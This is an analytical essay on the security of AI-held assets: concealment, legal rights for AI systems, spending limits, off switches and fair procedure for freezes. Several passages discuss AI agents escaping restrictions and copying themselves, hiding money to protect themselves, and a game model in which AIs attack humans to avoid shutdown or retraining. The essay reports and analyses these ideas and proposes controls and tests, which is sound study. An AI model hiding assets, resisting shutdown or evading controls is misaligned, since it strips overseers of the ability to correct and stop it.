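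Concealment is most worrying with the unstoppable autonomous agents that Allen and colleagues warn about. Someone might deploy such an agent deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

Modern agents already have a good deal of what Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy, because they act on what they perceive and learn. An unstoppable agent would also have execution autonomy, meaning others could not tamper with it or shut it down.

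Such an agent would belong in case C if nobody could find a principal. Allen and colleagues expect it to be difficult to regulate, because financial rules mainly apply to the firms that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An agent that holds its own keys and trades directly with other agents might rarely use those firms. If no human directs its transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

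They also cite instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. If the theory is right, an unstoppable agent would have a motive to protect its money, possibly by hiding it. But it would still have to pay for computing power, and the payment systems for agents run mostly on stablecoins, so it would probably have to keep at least some of its money in a form that an issuer can freeze.

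Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to this kind of independence. At the first, a human supplies everything the agent needs. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still stop it, however much money it has. At the third, it becomes persistent by running on many machines, and at the fourth it can also adapt its methods as conditions change. For an agent at the second level, moving money from stablecoins to ether would not address its greatest weakness, which is that its host can stop it.

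Qu and colleagues also consider who would control the money. Copies of an agent could keep separate wallets, share one that the developer set up, or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect shared wallets and profit-sharing to appear first, because developers would benefit from them. If so, most early agents that pay for themselves would have a human with a claim to their money, and would belong in case A or B. The developer might then be the one who decides whether to hide the assets.

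There is little evidence yet that agents can support themselves for long. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which the best agents completed about 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Models have become much more capable since that 2025 result, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

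An evaluator could test for concealment by giving a model a long task and a balance to spend on it, then varying the risk of losing the balance and whether the model could appeal a loss. If the model concealed more when the risk was higher, especially when it could not appeal, that would support the claim that insecurity leads to concealment. The evaluator would also need runs in which hiding the money didn't help with the task. Otherwise, a model trying to finish its work could look like one guarding its wealth.

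## Proposals to make AI-held assets more secure, or to keep them insecure

If an AI has a reason to hide money because its assets are insecure, a government could make those assets more secure. It could instead keep them insecure on purpose and rely on limits, freezes and off switches. Two less ambitious proposals leave ownership with humans. An AI could manage a budget that a person or company owns, and issuers could follow a fairer procedure when they freeze assets.

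### Private-law rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They aim to protect humans from AIs, so their proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

An AI in case C, which has no principal, would gain the most from legal rights of its own. It could demand its balance from a bank that closed its account, contest a forfeiture and sue a host that copied its key. It might recover much of the $116,000 that having no principal cost it in the $1 million portfolio. But its creditors could also sue it, and it still could not recover assets from a thief whom nobody can identify. To grant these rights, lawmakers would have to repeal the US state bans on AI personhood and go further than the Argentine bill on AI-run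 companies.

### The one-shot game

The argument starts from a model of conflict between humans and future AI systems that can do most economically valuable work, plan ahead, and have goals partly at odds with humans'. These systems have some chance of escaping human control, but a fight would be risky for them.

Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each can attack or ignore the other. Switching off or retraining an AI counts as an attack because either would stop it from achieving its present goals. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

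| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, fighting destroys part of those resources, and striking first is better than waiting for the other side to strike.

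If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 3,000 by doing the same and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking too. Attacking is better in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000.

Under current law, an AI's owner may delete it and keep everything it earns, and the police and courts would support the owner if the AI resisted. Threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrence, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

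A smaller reform would forbid owners to delete an AI but still let them take its earnings. Salib and Goldstein show that this can work with the payoffs above. If the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500 from the AIs' work, the AIs do better than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

But the result is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with less than 3,000. The protection also only makes humans worse off, so the AIs would doubt that it would last.

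### From one conflict to repeated trade

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. Humans might sell an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design. A court can enforce that sale, but an agreement not to attack would be worthless as a contract because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. In the model, an honest deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the threat of a lawsuit removes the gain from cheating.

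The other two rights protect what the AI earns. Without property rights, the AI's owner or a government could take the proceeds. Without tort rights (claims for wrongful harm), people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Foreigners could not recover what they had lent to these merchants, and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. A supplier who fears that an issuer will freeze an AI's wallet has a similar reason not to give the AI credit.

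An attack ends the game, but trade can continue. Trade yields 3 a round, so after 1,667 rounds it is worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Each side then does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but should still attack if it expects an attack. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them early to signal that humans intend to cooperate.

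This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of d per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a month and d is 0.99, endless trade is worth 300, so each round would have to yield more than 50 for trade to beat an attack. An AI that may lose its money or be offline next month has an even lower d.

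The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. In reality an attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so only future trade would give it a reason to hold back. The case for rights then depends on how much the two sides would gain from trade each year compared with what one could seize from the other, and there are no good estimates of either.

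Some evidence from human conflicts supports the general idea. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But voting is only loosely comparable to deciding whether to attack when attacking might win everything.

### Assadi's argument from precedent

*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) gives a different reason to expect peace, which would apply even if humans had no labour worth buying. Property is secure when people expect each other to respect it. If a group of AIs took all human wealth, each would have to worry about being the next victim.

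Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take that wealth and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

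The argument requires several AIs that cannot coordinate perfectly. A single AI that quickly overtook everyone else would have no rivals to fear. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at 5–10%. AIs that could fully trust each other would not need property rules either. AIs might instead agree to respect only each other's property.

That last possibility is the most worrying, because people have often taken one group's property while their own stayed secure. Assadi points out that the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the nineteenth century made other tribes less willing to trust American offers, but it did not make white Americans doubt the titles to their own farms.

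Assadi's better reply is that AIs are more likely to unite against humans if the law treats them as a separate class without rights. AIs that work in the same organisations as humans and own shares in the same companies would lose money if someone expropriated the humans.

The proposal also raises the question of who would pay to train an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would have to build AIs that choose to pay them back, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment (making an AI's goals match what humans want). Companies might instead move to a country that gives AIs no rights.

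### Revocation, stronger AIs and the power of wealth

Humans could revoke the rights once an AI had become rich. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would then lose the gains from trade. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

This reply is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but no one decides on humanity's behalf. A government with a budget deficit could take the AI's money now and leave others to bear the loss of trust. Salib told Filan that wars sometimes happen because a leader's private interests differ from the country's, and the same could be true of expropriation. A constitutional guarantee would be harder to revoke than an ordinary law.

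A much stronger AI might not need rights, because it could protect its own money and would have no use for anything humans sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself. But they argue that comparative advantage could keep trade going long after AIs became better than humans at every task.

Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 of paid work. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300, so the lawyer should hire the accountant. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

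This fails if the AI is short of something humans also need to live, such as energy. Filan added that wages might fall below what people need to survive, and Salib agreed that they might. If both sides could foresee when trade would stop being worthwhile, each would have a reason to attack before then. Assadi's argument is less vulnerable to these problems because it does not depend on human labour, but it works only if AIs fear each other.

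Secure wealth could itself make an AI dangerous by letting it buy computing power, weapons or political influence. The following example extends one from Salib and Goldstein. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% of the original total to each side, so both would accept an even split. If wealth raised the AI's chance of winning to 90%, fighting would be worth 72% to the AI and only 8% to humans, who would have to concede far more to avoid war.

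Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could require an AI to report how it uses computing power, and forbid it from buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight. Once the AI owned something, a court could fine it for breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction.

They add that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so in the worst case rights would only delay it. But a later conflict could be worse for humans if the AI used the time to grow stronger. The reply also relies heavily on the model, so if humans can keep control of such systems by other means, refusing them rights is safer than the model implies. For AIs that humans can easily control, Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference to safety.

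### Keeping AI-held assets easy to stop

Marino and Juels worry that cryptocurrency removes the points at which a bank or government could halt a harmful agent, and they want to add new ones.

In one hypothetical case, an operator tells an AI agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep attracting victims even after someone shuts the agent down. If investigators cannot link the contract to the agent, the agent can also keep operating and spend the proceeds.

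Marino and Juels call for research into several safeguards:

- Developers would test all agents before release for their ability to use cryptocurrency, including agents without a wallet, because an agent may learn to get one.
- Agents would have limits on their funds and spending, and some wallets would also need a signature from a human or a more trusted agent.
- Programmers would develop reversible transactions and off switches for smart contracts.
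- Exchanges and wallet companies would watch for harmful activity by AI agents.
- Platforms that can freeze funds, such as stablecoin issuers, could ask for proof that a human had approved an unusual payment.

These measures would make it easier to freeze an AI's assets, but some would also protect them. A daily limit of $500 would have stopped most of the AIXBT theft and the Lobstar Wilde transfer. However, an off switch gives attackers a new target, as the operators' dashboard did in the AIXBT case.

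One objection is that controls will lead operators to hide AI-held assets. Marino and Juels want to apply the limits only to AI agents so that other blockchain users will accept the limits, but an address does not show whether its holder is an AI. An operator who dislikes the limits therefore has a reason not to declare the agent.

The evidence on concealment gives little reason to expect this on a large scale, and a known principal usually loses more by hiding assets than by risking a freeze. The worry is therefore weak for most assets that AIs control today, but it is more serious for an AI in case C, which would lose everything in a freeze no matter how open it had been.

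Salib and Goldstein's model also suggests that the threat of a freeze gives an AI no reason to behave well if it expects to lose its assets whatever it does. But controls can let an agent keep its money for as long as it obeys the limits, which gives it a reason to obey them.

### A budget that a human or company owns

Another way to set such limits is to give the AI a budget that legally belongs to someone else. The newsletter article *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* proposes a modern version of the Roman *peculium*.

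Roman law did not allow slaves to own property, but a master could let a slave run a farm or shop with a fund called a peculium. Many slaves treated the fund as their own, and some used it to buy their freedom. But the fund legally belonged to the master, who could take it back at any time. Slaves were people whom the law wrongly denied rights, so the comparison with AI concerns only how the fund worked.

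The law protected the fund mainly to benefit people who traded with the slave. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master for up to the value of the fund. A master who had emptied it in bad faith was still liable for what he had removed.

The master could normally deduct what the slave owed him before other creditors were paid. Suppose a fund of 1,000 coins consisted entirely of trading stock, and the slave owed 300 to the master and 900 to a supplier. The supplier could recover at most 700. But if the master had known that the slave was trading with the fund, the supplier could ask for a proportional division, which would give the supplier 750 and the master 250. The jurist Gaius wrote that a master who had ordered the deal could be liable for more than the value of the fund.

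The slave had no such claim, so his security depended on custom and on the master's self-interest, since a slave who expected to keep the profits had a reason to work harder. If the master sold him, the fund stayed with the master unless the sale included it. A slave freed during the master's lifetime kept the fund unless the master withheld it, but a slave freed by will kept it only if the will granted it to him. When a slave died, the fund reverted to the master. The surviving legal texts give these rules but do not show how often masters took funds back from living slaves.

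In a few cases the law did restrain the more powerful party. Roman fathers had similar rights over the property of their adult sons, but from the time of Augustus a son serving as a soldier could leave his military earnings to whomever he chose. In the 160s, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus allowed a slave to appeal to a magistrate if someone had bought him with the slave's own money and then refused to free him as promised.

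A modern AI budget would start with a signed document that names the principal and states what the agent may buy and from whom. The money would sit in a separate wallet with limits on each payment and on total spending. The agent would need human approval to borrow, and the principal could suspend it at any time. Many wallets for AI agents already have some of these features.

The budget reduces the amount at risk. Suppose the bakery's agent holds $5,000 in cryptocurrency. If thefts occur at a rate of 0.03 a year and each takes 90% of the balance, the expected loss is $135 a year. If the baker keeps only $500 in the agent's wallet and the rest in a safe place, the expected loss from the wallet falls to $13.50 a year. The baker can also go to court over a default or a freeze.

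A principal can lose more than the wallet's limit if the agent can trade on credit. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The newsletter article therefore recommends separate limits on an agent's total exposure.

The AI's principal can still take the money back, as a Roman master could. This gives the AI little reason to invest in long-term trade or protect the property system, so the benefits that Salib, Goldstein and Assadi hope for may not appear.

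A principal could solve part of this problem by making a binding commitment. For example, a company could put $100,000 in a trust that pays for an AI's research for five years, with an independent trustee in charge of the money. The AI could not sue the trustee, but many US states allow trusts for a purpose and let whoever sets one up appoint someone to enforce it. Such a trust could plausibly bring the chance of a complete withdrawal below 2.9% a year, the threshold under which an AI does better with a principal than without one. An AI in case C would first need to find a person or company willing to take it on.

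### Fair procedure for freezes

Even a well-designed budget can be unusable for months if an issuer freezes it and gives no reason. A fair procedure would let issuers keep the power to freeze but require notice, reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares blockchain freezes with emergency powers in democracies. Constitutions often require that emergency measures have a basis in law, do no more than the emergency demands, and aim to restore normal conditions. Without such restraints, temporary powers can become permanent. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency that began in 1948.

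The question extends beyond stablecoins. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks that found 16 had active functions for freezing funds and 19 others could add them with fairly small changes.

One objection is that procedure gives a thief time to escape. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and studied the speed and results of 52 emergency interventions in detail. Where a small group of key holders could act alone, the median time to contain the incident was about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took about 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that required a wider vote took days or weeks.

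They calculate the loss from a slow response by multiplying the time to containment by the rate of loss. If thieves are taking $1 million an hour, a council that takes 75 minutes to contain the theft instead of 30 allows them to take another $750,000. This is a good argument against holding a hearing before a freeze, but it doesn't apply to a hearing afterwards, when the money can no longer move.

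Speed also did not guarantee success. By the study's measure, key holders contained 38% of losses or incidents, compared with 54% for councils. The figure for votes was 88%, but there were only five, and most were about recovering funds after the immediate danger had passed. The groups dealt with different kinds of incident, so the figures do not show that councils are better than key holders at stopping the same theft.

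Freezes of particular accounts or functions worked at least as well as freezes that stopped a whole application or network, and were slightly faster at the median. That supports a rule that issuers freeze no more than necessary. Part of the difference may be because responders choose a narrow freeze when they already know where the stolen money is.

A workable rule might let an issuer freeze tokens immediately but require it to publish a notice within three days, giving the reason for the freeze and naming any authority that requested it. A court could keep these details secret during an investigation. The freeze would end after 30 days unless an independent reviewer or a court extended it, and the holder could appeal at any point.

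The time limit should apply to each freeze, not to the power to freeze, because a team whose power has expired may be unable to stop a later theft. Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, had designed some of its pools so that its team could pause them only for a fixed period after launch. When an attacker struck in November 2025, that period had ended for the older pools, and the team could not stop the theft from them. It could still pause newer ones.

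Issuers could afford to review appeals, even if many came from thieves, because Wu and colleagues' count works out at roughly one newly blocked address a day on Ethereum across the two main stablecoins. Appeals would help small holders most, since they can rarely afford a lawsuit like those against Tether.

An AI in case C has no standing to appeal, so lawmakers could require the reviewer to examine every freeze and consider evidence from any source. The reviewer could then unfreeze an address without deciding who owned it.

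With the earlier portfolio, an AI in case C would expect to have about $17,000 more of its $250,000 in stablecoins after five years if automatic review cut its loss in a freeze from the whole balance to 15%, the share a known principal loses. For a known principal, cutting the loss from 15% to 5% would be worth only about $2,000, because theft is a much larger part of the risk.

### The four options compared

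The table shows how each option would change the five main risks. For private-law rights, it assumes an AI that now has no principal.

| Option | Closure | Freeze | Forfeiture | Default | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-law rights | The AI could claim its balance, but a bank could still refuse it as a customer | The AI could appeal or sue | The AI could file a claim | The AI could sue, and its suppliers could sue it | Helps if the thief or host is identifiable |
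| Deliberate insecurity | More likely | More likely and faster | Easier for the state | More likely, because suppliers expect the AI to lose its money | Spending limits reduce losses, but off switches can attract attackers |
| Budget with a human or corporate owner | The owner gets the balance | Less money at risk, and the owner can appeal | The owner can file a claim | The owner can sue, and limits cap the loss | Limits cap the loss |
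| Fair procedure for freezes | No change unless the rules also cover bank accounts | Shorter and easier to reverse | Little change, since US federal law already requires notice and allows claims | Slightly less likely, because the AI is more likely to keep its money | No direct protection, but fast freezes remain possible |
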